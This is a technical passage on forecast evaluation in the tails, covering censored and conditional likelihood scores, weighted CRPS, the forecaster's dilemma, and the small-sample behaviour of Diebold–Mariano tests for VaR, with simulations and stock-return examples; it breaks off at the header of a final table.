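The inequality log x ≤ x − 1 shows where the error comes from:

E[w(y)(log f(y) − log g(y))] ≤ ∫ w(y)f(y) dy − ∫ w(y)g(y) dy.

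With constant weights the right side is zero, so no forecast can beat the true density. With a tail weight, a forecaster can make it positive by moving probability into the tail. The forecast must then give less probability to other outcomes, but the score gives those outcomes little weight.

A sharp cut-off makes the problem worse. If the weight w is one above 24.6 and zero below, the top-scoring forecast rules out every volatility below 24.6, although 95% of outcomes fall there. The same flaw favours B over A, the two log-normal forecasts from the previous section, in which the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3 under A and 0.45 under B. B has the higher density everywhere above 24.6, so it scores higher on every day in the tail and the same on all others, even if A is the true distribution.

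The both-tails weight, 1 − φ(x)/φ(0), also favours a wrong forecast. When the true distribution is standard normal, the forecast with the highest expected score has two peaks, at about −1.18 and 1.18, and a density of zero at the centre, where the true density is highest.

### Conditional and censored likelihood

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, proposed two replacements. For the right tail beyond a threshold r, the conditional likelihood score is

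1{y > r} · log[f(y)/(1 − F(r))],

and the censored likelihood score is

1{y > r} · log f(y) + 1{y ≤ r} · log F(r).

The conditional score divides the density by the forecast probability of the tail, so moving probability into the tail without changing the tail's shape does not raise the score. The censored score leaves the density undivided and, on every day outside the tail, adds log F(r), which falls when a forecaster moves probability into the tail.

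The table scores forecasts A and B with r = 24.6. A gives the tail a probability of 5%, and B gives it 13.6%.

| Volatility | Weighted: A | Weighted: B | Conditional: A | Conditional: B | Censored: A | Censored: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| 27 | −4.93 | −4.27 | −1.93 | −2.28 | −4.93 | −4.27 |
| 40 | −8.75 | −6.18 | −5.75 | −4.19 | −8.75 | −6.18 |

If A is the truth, B leads by an average of 0.041 a day on the weighted log score, while A leads by 0.009 on the conditional score and 0.050 on the censored score. Over 250 independent days, the expected test statistic is 3.1 in favor of B on the weighted score, 1.3 in favor of A on the conditional score and 3.5 in favor of A on the censored score.

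Both scores extend to smooth weights between 0 and 1. Write c_f for ∫ w(x)f(x) dx, the average weight under the forecast. The scores become

conditional: w(y) log[f(y)/c_f],

censored: w(y) log f(y) + (1 − w(y)) log(1 − c_f).

Diks and colleagues justify these formulas by imagining a coin toss that determines how each outcome y is recorded. With probability w(y), its exact value is kept; otherwise, the record shows only that it was discarded. The censored score is the log-likelihood of this record, averaged over the toss, omitting a term that is the same for every forecast. The conditional score uses only the kept values and their distribution given that they were kept.

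This also shows why the scores are proper. Let f_w = w·f/c_f be the reweighted forecast. On the conditional score, the truth's expected lead over f is c times the Kullback–Leibler distance from h to f_w, which can't be negative. The censored score adds a second distance,

c log(c/c_f) + (1 − c) log[(1 − c)/(1 − c_f)],

which is zero only if the forecast gives the region the right total weight.

In the example with w = Φ, the average weight is ½ under the truth and ⅔ under the wrong density 2φΦ. Rescoring gives the following results.

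| Score | Average lead of the truth | Observations until the expected statistic reaches 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted log score | 0.307 | 41 |
| Weighted log score | −0.097 | 30, in favor of the wrong density |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.047 | 63 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.106 | 49 |

When two forecasts have the same c_f, the extra terms cancel and all three weighted comparisons give the same difference every day. In the previous section's five-day comparison, A and B both have a median of 15 and are symmetric in logarithms, so c_f is ½ for each and the improper weighting did not affect the result. Comparing the values of c_f is therefore a quick way to check whether improper weighting could have distorted an older result.

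The threshold or weight function must be the same for both forecasts on a given date, and users must fix it before seeing the outcome. It can change over time, and Diks and colleagues suggest basing it on a policy, such as an inflation target, or on a quantile of past data.

### What the two scores leave out

The conditional score does not depend on the total probability of the tail. Suppose a forecaster gives the tail a probability of 1% instead of the true 5% but gets its shape right. The forecast has the same conditional score as the true density every day, but its censored score is lower by an average of 0.041. This omission is serious for VaR because the tail probability determines how often losses exceed a given level.

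An example from *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* makes the difference easy to see. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange ones and three blue ones, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. Jim believes the numbers are one, four and one, and his friend Pam believes they are two, one and three. Pam is closer to the truth overall, with an expected log score 0.203 higher, but Jim has the right chance of winning. If only the silver ball matters, the scores compare as follows:

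- The weighted log score favors Pam by 0.116, because she overstates the chance of silver.
- The conditional score is a tie, because the region contains only one outcome.
- The censored score favors Jim by 0.070.

The censored score ignores the shape of the forecast outside the region of interest. A forecast can be badly wrong about ordinary days without penalty, as long as it gives them the right total probability. That suits a user who cares only about the tail, but the score can't be used to judge the rest of the distribution.

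The censored likelihood in the Berkowitz tail test can't replace the censored score, because it uses the normal density of the normal score z, whereas the censored score uses the forecast density of the outcome y. The two densities are related by f(y) = φ(z) · dz/dy, and the slope dz/dy differs between forecasts. For example, an outcome of 4 has a normal score of 4 under a standard normal forecast, but only 2.9 under a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and variance 1. The t forecast therefore gets a much higher φ(z), whichever forecast is right. The Berkowitz test itself doesn't have this problem, because it compares different parameters for the same set of normal scores.

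### Weighted ranked probability scores

Gneiting and Ranjan start from the CRPS instead of the log score. Their threshold-weighted version is

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

For each x, the squared term measures the error of F(x) as a forecast of whether the outcome will be at or below x. Its expected value is smallest when F(x) is the true probability. The weight depends on x, not on the outcome, so it cannot move that minimum, and the integral is proper. In the example with w = Φ, the true distribution's expected score is about 0.050 lower than the wrong forecast's.

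*Weighted scoring rules*, a page in the documentation of the scoringrules software package, traces this kind of weighting to a 1976 paper by James Matheson and Robert Winkler. It also reports that the score can be computed more simply by transforming the forecast and the outcome and then applying the ordinary CRPS. For a weight of one above r and zero below, the transformation replaces every value below r with r, so with r = 24.6, volatilities of 12 and 20 receive the same score.

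The quantile-weighted version instead weights the tick loss at each level τ by v(τ). It is proper because tick loss is consistent at every level and v(τ) is fixed in advance. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, point out that the region it evaluates depends on the forecast. If v(τ) is one above the 95% level and zero below it, the score evaluates forecast A above 24.6 and forecast B above 31.4. A bank that must report VaR at a given level would naturally use this version, while the threshold version is better for someone concerned about a fixed value, such as a volatility of 40.

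### General constructions

Holzmann and Klar turn any proper scoring rule into a weighted one by applying it to the reweighted forecast f_w and multiplying the result by w(y). The expected score is then c times the expected score f_w would have if outcomes came from h, so it is best when f_w = h. With the log score, this gives the conditional likelihood score.

Every score built this way ignores the total probability of the region, because multiplying the forecast by a constant within the region leaves f_w unchanged. Holzmann and Klar therefore add a strictly proper score for the yes-or-no event that the outcome falls in the region. If this is also a log score, the sum is the censored likelihood score. Another choice leads to a score that Justinas Pelenis proposed in 2014,

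w(y) log f(y) + w(y) − c_f.

Pelenis's score corrects the weighted log score directly by penalising a forecast for the probability it places in the region. In the example with w = Φ, the true density beats the wrong forecast by 0.070, which is between its leads on the conditional and censored scores. Holzmann and Klar note that Pelenis's score puts less emphasis on the region's total probability than the censored score does.

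They also require two forecasts that agree throughout the region to receive the same score whatever happens. The threshold-weighted CRPS meets this condition for a single tail, but not for an interval. If the region is inflation between 1% and 3%, the score also depends on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability between inflation below 1% and inflation above 3%.

In *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* (journal version 2026), De Punder, Diks, Laeven and van Dijk reverse the order of the steps by censoring both the forecast and the outcome before applying the original score. All values outside the region become a single outcome, whose probability is the total the forecast gave them. They prove that if the original score is strictly proper for the censored distributions, the resulting score identifies the true density within the region without an added score.

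Applying the method to the log score gives the censored likelihood score again. The CRPS depends on distances between outcomes, so the censored outcome must have a location. For a single tail, placing it at the threshold gives the threshold-weighted CRPS. For an interval, the method splits the outside probability between the two endpoints in fixed proportions, so the score no longer depends on how the forecaster divided that probability.

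The method also produces new scores. The censored quadratic score for the right tail is

2f(y) − Q if y > r, and 2F(r) − Q if y ≤ r,

where Q = ∫ f(x)² dx + F(r)², with the integral running from r upward. Unlike the log score, it stays finite when the forecast density at the outcome is zero. But it has a drawback of its own. The truth's expected lead is

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx + (F(r) − G(r))²,

where G is the true distribution function and the integral again starts at r. If volatility is expressed as 0.15 instead of 15%, the first term becomes 100 times larger and the second stays the same, so the choice of units can change the ranking. The censored likelihood score does not have this problem, which makes it the better default unless near-zero densities are a concern.

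### Simulations

In their 2008 working paper, Diks and colleagues compared a standard normal forecast with a t forecast (five degrees of freedom, variance 1). They drew 10,000 samples of 500 and of 2,000 independent outcomes, always from one of these two distributions. They scored the forecasts on the region below a threshold r and used one-sided tests at the 5% level.

When the outcomes were normal, the weighted log score had excellent power for thresholds above 2 or between −2 and 0. At other thresholds it almost never favored the normal forecast and often significantly favored the t forecast. The t density is higher than the normal density in the center and beyond about 2.5 standard deviations, and lower in between, so the expected score difference changes sign several times as the threshold moves. These false rejections were more frequent with 2,000 outcomes than with 500.

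With a positive threshold, the conditional and censored scores favored the correct forecast in 50% to 80% of samples of 500 outcomes and in nearly all samples of 2,000. As the threshold moved into the left tail, the conditional score lost power because fewer outcomes counted. The censored score kept more power, especially when the true distribution was normal. Both scores favored the wrong forecast in less than 5% of samples, except that the censored score did so more often at low thresholds when the true distribution was the t-distribution and samples had 500 outcomes. This problem shrank considerably with 2,000 outcomes.

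Checking the test's size requires two different forecasts that are equally wrong. No pair was found that stayed equally wrong at every tail threshold, so the check used a region around the center instead. With a standard normal truth and forecasts centered at −0.2 and 0.2, rejection rates were close to the nominal level even with 100 observations. This result is reassuring about size in the center but provides little evidence about size in a tail.

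### Stock returns

Diks and colleagues also compared two forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns. Both came from the same GARCH model, one with t-distributed shocks and the other with Laplace shocks, which usually had fatter tails. They estimated the models on rolling windows of 2,000 days and evaluated 5,115 forecasts from December 1987 to March 2008. The thresholds were the 5% and 1% quantiles of returns in each window. Positive values in the table favor the t forecast.

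| Score | Average difference, 5% | Test statistic, 5% | Average difference, 1% | Test statistic, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted log score | −0.0053 | −4.82 | −0.0032 | −3.84 |
| Censored normal likelihood | −0.0081 | −5.27 | −0.0068 | −4.38 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0.0016 | 2.33 | 0.0008 | 1.82 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.0016 | 1.54 | 0.0012 | 1.37 |

The two improper comparisons strongly favor the Laplace forecast, and the two proper ones favor the t forecast. The true density is unknown here, so Diks and colleagues checked each model's implied VaR forecasts. Returns fell below the 1% quantile forecast on 1.04% of days with t shocks and on 0.55% with Laplace shocks. At the 5% level, the rates were 5.32% and 4.07%. Coverage tests rejected the Laplace forecasts at both levels (p = 0.0004 and 0.0016) but not the t forecasts. The Laplace model overstated the risk, with an average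 99% VaR of 2.79% compared with 2.47% for the t model.

These checks support the ranking by the proper scores. The scores alone would have been inconclusive, because only one of their four statistics exceeds 1.96, even with 20 years of daily data. At the 5% threshold, the censored score has the same average difference as the conditional score, but its standard error is about 50% larger.

### The old weighting in current work

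Researchers still use the improper weighting. In *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness*, Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar (2025) compare a model with time-varying volatility and skewness with simpler ones in forecasting output, inflation and the spread between corporate and government bond yields. Their main results include log scores with the both-tails weight, for which they cite Amisano and Giacomini. Their printed formula integrates w(y) log f(y) over all y and omits the outcome, presumably by mistake.

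They also report a weighted CRPS for comparison. For US inflation, the new model beat a model without skewness on both measures at every horizon from one to eight quarters. Its weighted log scores were 0.3% to 1.3% better, and its weighted CRPS was 9% to 18% lower. For the US bond spread, the new model had the lower weighted CRPS at every horizon but the worse weighted log score at four of the eight. The weighting may not be the only cause of this conflict, because the log score is also more sensitive to a few extreme misses.

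Ferreira and colleagues find that standard stochastic-volatility models tend to overstate uncertainty. If those models put more probability in the tails, the improper weight favours them, and the weighted log scores probably understate the new model's advantage for inflation.

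## Can forecasts be judged on extreme outcomes alone, and does weighting a tail add power?

A forecaster judged only on dates with extreme outcomes does best by always predicting extremes, however unlikely they are. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. It arises when people respond to a crash or a flood by looking for the forecasters who predicted it.

### Selecting dates by their outcome

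Suppose volatility follows the same log-normal distribution every day, with a median of 15 and a mean of 15.7. Each day, one forecaster reports the mean and another reports 28.

| Days scored | Mean squared error, forecast of 15.7 | Mean squared error, forecast of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 23 | 175 |
| Days with volatility above 24.6 | 164 | 12 |

The second forecaster scores better on the extreme days because 28 is the average volatility on days when volatility exceeds 24.6. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that squared error restricted to outcomes above a threshold t is smallest for the forecast E[Y | Y > t], so this score does not penalize false alarms.

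Density forecasts have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and its own mean μ. The means are themselves normal with mean 0 and variance 1/3, so the outcomes overall are standard normal. The perfect forecaster knows μ, the unconditional forecaster always issues the standard normal distribution, and the "extremist" knows μ but adds 2.5 to it. The top 5% of outcomes are those above 1.64.

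| Forecaster | Squared error, all | Squared error, top 5% | Log score, all | Log score, top 5% | Censored likelihood, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | −1.22 | −2.30 | −0.16 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | −1.42 | −3.03 | −0.20 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | −5.90 | −1.88 | −2.21 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the selected outcomes. The censored likelihood score, which focuses on the same tail but uses every date, ranks the forecasters correctly.

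Lerch and colleagues found that the extremist loses its advantage when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts most extremes. But a smaller upward bias still improves the restricted scores, provided it is less than twice the average amount by which the top 5% of outcomes exceed the perfect forecaster's mean. That average is 2.06σ², where σ² is the unpredictable share of the variance, so the limit on the bias is 2.75 when σ² is 2/3 and 0.41 when it is 0.1.

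An evaluator can legitimately select dates using information that was available beforehand, such as keeping only days that follow a VIX close above 30. A forecaster who used the VIX correctly issued the true distribution given that information, so the outcomes on those days still follow the forecast distributions, and a proper score still favors these forecasts on average. A forecaster who ignored the VIX may do badly, which reflects a real weakness in the forecasts. Selecting dates by outcome instead leaves outcomes that follow a truncated distribution, which nobody could have known to forecast. Lerch and colleagues make the same argument for selecting dates by the forecast itself.

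### The dilemma in real comparisons

Lerch and colleagues also scored forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For the current quarter, a model with time-varying parameters and volatility had a lower, and so better, average CRPS than a model with constant ones, 0.143 compared with 0.167. When only the roughly 10% of quarters with inflation above 0.98% were scored, the constant model did better, with 0.214 compared with 0.236. The threshold-weighted CRPS again favored the time-varying model, 0.018 compared with 0.026. Scoring only the high-inflation quarters also made all four models in the study look better at forecasting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

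They computed log scores by replacing each simulated density with a normal density of the same mean and variance. They show that this approximation makes the conditional and censored likelihood scores improper, so they did not use either one here.

In weather forecasting, the choice of score has contributed to a dispute over whether AI models can predict extremes. Biegert and colleagues compared three AI models with a physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to win when only observed records counted, while the AI models generally won on weighted scores that used all dates. The AI models predicted records too rarely, so most of their errors were misses. The physics-based model's errors were mostly false alarms, which are excluded when only observed records count.

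The weighted scores also treat these errors unequally. With the weighted squared error, a false alarm receives three times the penalty of a miss when the forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides. That score also rewards forecasts of the mean, which models trained on squared error are trained to predict.

### Five observations in the tail

Unweighted proper scores also avoid the dilemma, so weighting needs another justification. One possibility is that weighting makes a test better at detecting differences in the tail.

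Lerch and colleagues checked this by repeating an experiment by Diks and colleagues. They drew independent standard normal outcomes and used two-sided Diebold–Mariano tests to compare the correct density with a t density that had five degrees of freedom and variance 1. The weighted scores covered outcomes below a threshold r. They chose the sample size for each r so that the expected number of outcomes below it was always five.

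With weighted scores, correct rejections became more frequent as the threshold r moved into the left tail. But the sample also grew, from 32 observations at r = −1 to 805 at r = −2.5, so the focus on extremes may not explain the increase. Lerch and colleagues found that the unweighted log score had competitive power on the same samples.

The rejection rates below are rough estimates of the power of a test based on each score. They assume that the test statistic is normally distributed, which is a crude approximation for the censored score because so few observations fall in the tail.

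| | r = −2 (220 observations) | r = −2.5 (805 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected statistic, log score | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Expected statistic, censored likelihood | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Correct rejections, log score | 43% | 93% |
| Correct rejections, censored likelihood | 16% | 49% |

The same approximation puts false rejections, in favor of the t density, at 0.2% or less for both scores.

The log score does better here because the two densities also differ in the center, and the censored score discards that evidence. Lerch and colleagues connect this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two fully specified distributions. Among tests with a given size, the most powerful one rejects when the likelihood ratio is large, or equivalently when

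Σ [log f₁(yₜ) − log f₀(yₜ)]

exceeds a critical value, where f₀ is the density under the null hypothesis and f₁ the alternative. This sum is the total difference in log score. A one-sided Diebold–Mariano test on the log score uses the same sum and differs only in estimating the critical value from the data.

In their one-sided simulations, the unweighted log score had much higher power than the weighted scores at low thresholds. For thresholds between 0 and 1, tests on the weighted CRPS and the conditional likelihood appeared to have more power than the theoretical maximum, but only because they rejected a true null more than 5% of the time.

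### When the better forecast has the heavier tail

The lemma does not cover two forecasts that are both wrong, so Lerch and colleagues designed a second experiment to suit weighted scores, with 100 observations in each sample. It used three densities that were identical below zero. Above zero, one was normal, one was a heavy-tailed t density with four degrees of freedom, and the third was an equal mixture of the two. The mixture should beat whichever of the other two is not the true density.

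When the true distribution was normal, tests using the censored likelihood and the weighted CRPS favored the mixture over the heavy-tailed density more often as the threshold rose. When it was heavy-tailed, the tests' correct rejections fell toward zero and their false rejections in favor of the normal density increased.

This happens because, once the threshold lies above every outcome in the sample, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecast gives the tail, and the forecast that gives it less scores better. With a threshold of 4, about 44% of samples from the heavy-tailed density contain no exceedance. In those samples, the normal forecast's censored score is better by 0.004 every day. The apparent gain in power when the true density was normal may therefore come partly from a bias toward lighter tails. Coelho proves similarly that, for interval and quantile forecasts,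 no valid test has much power when exceedances are scarce enough, and that the extra rejections of the Diebold–Mariano test are errors.

### A different null hypothesis

Holzmann and Klar reply that weighting a tail changes the hypotheses being tested. An unweighted test compares two complete densities. If only a region A is of interest, the null hypothesis is that the true density equals p₀ within A, and the alternative is that it equals p₁ there. Each hypothesis fixes only the total probability outside A, so many distributions fit it, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma no longer implies that the unweighted log score gives the most powerful test.

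For this problem, Holzmann and Klar prove that the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test among those based on scores that ignore the density's shape outside A. This test also maximizes the lowest power over all distributions that fit the alternative. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* adds a generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma under which the censored likelihood ratio test is uniformly most powerful, and shows that the conditional likelihood allows no such test. Holzmann and Klar's proofs assume independent observations and an exact critical value. The Diebold–Mariano test uses an estimated one, so the guarantee does not fully apply to it.

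They also explain why the earlier simulations showed so little gain. In the first experiment of Lerch and colleagues, the normal and t densities differed equally in both tails, so focusing on one tail discarded half the evidence. In the second, every forecast was correct on the left, so there were no errors there for the weighting to remove.

Weighting should help when errors elsewhere hide or offset those in the region of interest. Holzmann and Klar simulated this with samples of 100 standard normal outcomes and two mirror-image forecasts. Forecast 1 had a heavy left tail and a correct right half, while forecast 2 had a correct left half and a heavy right tail. The two were equally wrong overall, and tests with unweighted scores favored forecast 1 in about 2.5% of samples, the rate expected by chance. A user who cares only about the right half should prefer forecast 1, and the weighted tests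 detected its advantage much more often. With a threshold at zero, the expected test statistic is about 1.5 for the censored score and 0 for the unweighted log score. The rejection rate for the conditional likelihood score rose quickly as the threshold increased, but then fell to zero as too few outcomes exceeded the threshold.

In another simulation, the first forecast was correct everywhere and the second was wrong only on the left. Unweighted tests often favored the first, but this preference is irrelevant to a user interested only in positive outcomes, because the two forecasts are identical there.

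### Stock returns

Holzmann and Klar found similar patterns in daily returns from 2009 to 2016. They compared GARCH models with normal, t and skewed t shocks over about 1,500 one-day forecasts. The table gives Diebold–Mariano statistics, and positive values favor the second model.

| Comparison | Log score, all days | Censored, losses over 1% | Censored, gains over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500: normal or t | 3.31 | 2.61 | −1.77 |
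| S&P 500: t or skewed t | 1.38 | 2.04 | 2.79 |
| Deutsche Bank: t or skewed t | −0.39 | 2.38 | −1.33 |

For Deutsche Bank shares, the unweighted test found no difference, while the censored score favored the skewed t model for losses. Holzmann and Klar call the t model clearly superior for gains, which seems too strong because none of its right-tail statistics reaches 1.96 in absolute value. They also test many combinations of models, scores and regions without correcting for the number of tests, so a single statistic just above 2 is weak evidence. The S&P comparison of normal and t shocks is a more convincing example of differences between regions of the distribution. The t model's clear overall lead there comes from losses. For gains over 1%, the conditional likelihood significantly favored the normal model, with a statistic of −3.85.

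### What no score can separate

A weighted score evaluates a tail above some threshold. However, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that expected scores cannot reliably identify how fast the tail decays, as measured by the tail index.

The argument uses a mixture. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, and let a forecaster issue F = λH + (1 − λ)G with a small λ. Far enough out, H dominates, so F has the wrong tail for every positive λ. Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of forecast P when outcomes follow Q. Since outcomes from F come from H with probability λ,

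S(F, F) = λS(F, H) + (1 − λ)S(F, G).

A proper score guarantees that S(F, F) ≤ S(G, F) and S(F, H) ≥ S(H, H). Combining these gives

0 ≤ S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] · [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

If the last bracket is finite, the right side goes to zero as λ does. The forecast with the wrong tail can therefore score arbitrarily close to the true distribution. This holds for every proper score that meets the integrability conditions, including weighted scores.

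In the volatility example, a forecast could mix the true log-normal with 0.1% of a Pareto distribution that starts at 15 and has a tail index of 1.5. The mixture has infinite variance and gives volatility above 100 a probability of about 1 in 17,000, compared with 1 in 8 billion under the true distribution. Yet its density is always at least 99.9% of the true density, so its daily log score is never more than about 0.001 lower than that of the true distribution.

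Forecasting the tail index directly does not help, because no loss is strictly consistent for it. If two distributions have tail indices of 1.5 and 3, every mixture of them has an index of 1.5, that of the heavier tail. Under a strictly consistent loss, the difference in expected loss between forecasting 3 and forecasting 1.5 would change linearly and switch sign as the share of the first distribution rose from zero to one. The two forecasts would therefore tie at some mixture, but strict consistency requires 1.5 to have the lower expected loss there. Under mild conditions, forecasting other quantities alongside the tail index does not solve the problem either, although it does for expected shortfall.

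Allen and colleagues show that using a whole family of proper scores does not solve the problem. If some score in the family always kept a minimum gap between the truth and every heavier-tailed forecast, the family's largest gap would be infinite whenever the truth had a heavier tail than the forecast. Such a family could not usefully rank two imperfect forecasts. They propose checking tail calibration instead.

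Scores can still be useful for tails despite these results. Given enough data, the true distribution will score better than any particular competitor under a strictly proper score, but no single sample size is enough for every competitor. Part of the difficulty also comes from the data. If the mixture above were the truth, 78% of 250-day samples would contain no draw from the Pareto component, and no method could recognize its tail in those samples. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need a high quantile or ES, which can be scored, rather than the tail index.

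### When to weight a tail

A tail-weighted comparison is worthwhile if the user cares only about the tail and the forecasts may differ elsewhere. For example, a bank might use a density only to set capital against large losses. If it compared models by an unweighted log score, it might reject the best one for this purpose because of errors on ordinary days, which don't matter to it.

The unweighted log score is the better default for finding out which of two complete densities is closer to the truth, even when the suspected error is in the tail. Raising the threshold in search of a significant result is risky because the test increasingly favours the forecast with the lighter tail. It seems best to choose a threshold that leaves enough exceedances and to report the unweighted result as well. If the two results conflict, the choice of forecast depends on whether errors outside the tail matter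 to the user.

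## What goes wrong when few outcomes fall in the tail?

On a day without an exceedance, two tail-quantile forecasts differ in tick loss by an amount computable the day before. The evidence about which is better comes from how often exceedances occur and how large they are, and at high quantile levels a year of data contains only a few exceedances.

### Exceedances are the effective sample

Writing tick loss as (1 − τ)(q − y) + (y − q)₊ and subtracting B's loss from A's gives the differential from the earlier comparison of two quantile forecasts:

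d = (1 − τ)(q_A − q_B) + (y − q_A)₊ − (y − q_B)₊.

Let A be the lower, less cautious forecast, and let H = q_B − q_A be the gap. On a day without an exceedance, d = −(1 − τ)H, which slightly favors A. When the outcome exceeds both forecasts, d = τH, which favors B. One such day offsets 39 days without an exceedance at the 97.5% level and 99 at the 99% level.

A 250-day window contains about six exceedances of a correct 97.5% quantile forecast, and two or three of a correct 99% forecast. Coelho therefore treats the number of exceedances, not the number of days, as the sample size of a tail comparison. Having so few exceedances also biases the censored likelihood score toward lighter tails.

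A simple case shows what this does to the Diebold–Mariano test. As in the earlier example with forecasts of 20 and 24, suppose that both forecasts stay fixed and no outcome falls between them. If x of n days exceed both, and the differentials are not autocorrelated,

DM = [x/n − (1 − τ)] / √[(x/n)(1 − x/n)/n].

At the 99% level with 250 days, the statistic is minus infinity for no exceedances, −1.5 for one, −0.4 for two, 1.1 for five and 2.0 for eight. If the true exceedance rate is 1%, the two forecasts are equally good, and the test should favor each in 2.5% of samples. Instead, it favors A in the 8.1% of samples with no exceedances and B in the 0.4% with at least eight. At the 97.5% level, it favors A in the 5.0% of samples with two or fewer exceedances, and B in 0.5%.

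The lopsidedness arises because x determines both the average and the standard error. A sample with too few exceedances makes A look too good and also makes the standard error too small, which inflates the statistic. A sample with too many makes B look too good, but the larger standard error then limits the size of the statistic.

### Significant results with the wrong sign

Bauer simulated cases where one forecast really is better. In the simpler design, daily returns were independent draws from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. Bauer used a two-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level to compare the true VaR with the VaR from a standard normal distribution, over 50,000 simulated samples. A second design added volatility that persists and rises more after losses than after gains, and both forecasters knew each day's volatility. The table shows how often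 the test significantly favored each forecast.

| VaR level, design and forecast favored | 251 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, constant volatility: correct | 0.9% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| 99%, constant volatility: wrong | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 99%, changing volatility: correct | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| 99%, changing volatility: wrong | 10.1% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
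| 95%, constant volatility: correct | 11.3% | 11.8% | 14.7% | 25.7% |
| 90%, constant volatility: correct | 18.2% | 26.0% | 41.5% | 76.8% |

With changing volatility and one year of data, about 95% of the significant results at the 99% level favored the wrong forecast. Even with four years of data, wrong results slightly outnumbered correct ones. At the 95% and 90% levels, no design shown gave wrong results in more than 0.3% of samples.

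The normal distribution puts the 99% VaR at 2.33 standard deviations, while the true value is 2.65. For a $1 million portfolio, Bauer translates this into a VaR of about $23,000 instead of $26,100. Losses exceed the normal forecast on 1.5% of days, or about four days a year, and the outcomes on almost all the remaining days favor that forecast.

The larger number of exceedances only partly explains the better results at the lower levels. At 95%, the normal VaR is 1.64 standard deviations and the true one 1.51, so the wrong forecast is now the more cautious one and the correct one scores better on quiet days. Bauer separated the direction of the error from its source by having a forecaster report the wrong quantile of the true distribution. When the target was the 99% VaR, the test detected a forecaster who reported the 99.5% quantile in 14.4% of one-year samples, but one who reported the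 98% quantile in only 2.5%. With one year of data, the test is therefore unlikely to detect a bank that understates its risk to save capital. With ten years of data, the rates were 45% and 52%, so the test no longer detected excessive caution more often.

The test statistics were heavily skewed in the short samples. To find out why, Bauer also divided the average differentials by their true standard deviation, taken from the simulations. The comparison confirmed that the variance estimate was often too low in samples with the wrong sign. Changing volatility makes this worse because it scales each day's differential, so a few turbulent days dominate the average.

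Scoring VaR and ES together helped only in longer samples. At the 99% level with constant volatility, it raised the test's power from 15% to 36% with 2,500 days, but with 251 days the test favored the wrong forecast in 8.6% of samples and the correct one in 0.5%. Bauer also cites simulations by Deng and Qiu at the 97.5% and 95% levels, in which a one-sided test seldom preferred the inferior forecast. But Bauer found that the test favored the wrong forecast in about 10% of samples at 97.5% with one year of data, so the results probably differ because the studies compared different forecasts.

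The model confidence set has the same problem. Bauer applied it to five volatility models at a 75% confidence level, in simulations with very fat-tailed shocks. For the 99% VaR and 251 days, it eliminated the true model in 22% of samples, but eliminated the same model with normal shocks in only 2%. The set kept the best model slightly more often than the nominal 75%, but a user who read the eliminations as a ranking would have concluded that the true model was worse than the version with normal shocks.

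### A limit for every test

Coelho proves a limit on how few exceedances any test can manage with. In the proof, the outcome either stays below both forecasts or reaches the higher one. The probability that it reaches the higher one is either p = 1 − τ, which makes the forecasts equally good, or (1 + k)p, where k is at most 1, which makes the higher forecast better. The test only has to decide which probability is true.

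The Kullback–Leibler distance between the two possibilities is at most k²p/(1 − p) per day, so over T independent days it is at most T times that. A general inequality then says that the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least ½ exp(−T · k²p/(1 − p)). If both are to be no larger than δ, the test needs

T ≥ [(1 − p)/(k²p)] · log(1/(4δ)).

Multiplying the minimum number of days by p gives the expected number of exceedances at the nominal rate, (1 − p)/k² · log(1/(4δ)), which barely depends on the quantile level. With k = 0.5 and δ = 5%, about six exceedances are expected, which requires at least 58 days at the 90% level, 251 days at 97.5% and 637 days at 99%. Halving k to 0.25 multiplies all of these numbers by four.

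Real tests need more data because they don't start with two fully specified candidates. The outcomes in this construction are bounded, so the limit comes from rarity alone, not heavy tails. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, use a related simplification for an absolute test. They assume that the VaR is correct and that the distance from VaR to ES is understated by a given factor, then approximate the required sample size with a series of yes-or-no variables.

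### Critical values that allow for the skew

Coelho also simulated equally good forecasts using prediction intervals and the interval score instead of single quantiles and tick loss. Forecaster A's interval was 15% narrower than the correct one, and forecaster B's was wider than the correct one by just enough to have the same expected score as A's. The narrower interval corresponds to the less cautious quantile forecast, and a miss (an outcome outside the interval) corresponds to an exceedance.

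The table shows how often two-sided 5% tests favored the narrower 99% interval, which should happen 2.5% of the time. The t-distributed outcomes have three degrees of freedom and a varying volatility that both forecasters know.

| Outcomes | Days | Expected misses of A | Diebold–Mariano | Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | Fixed smoothing | Bootstrap-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
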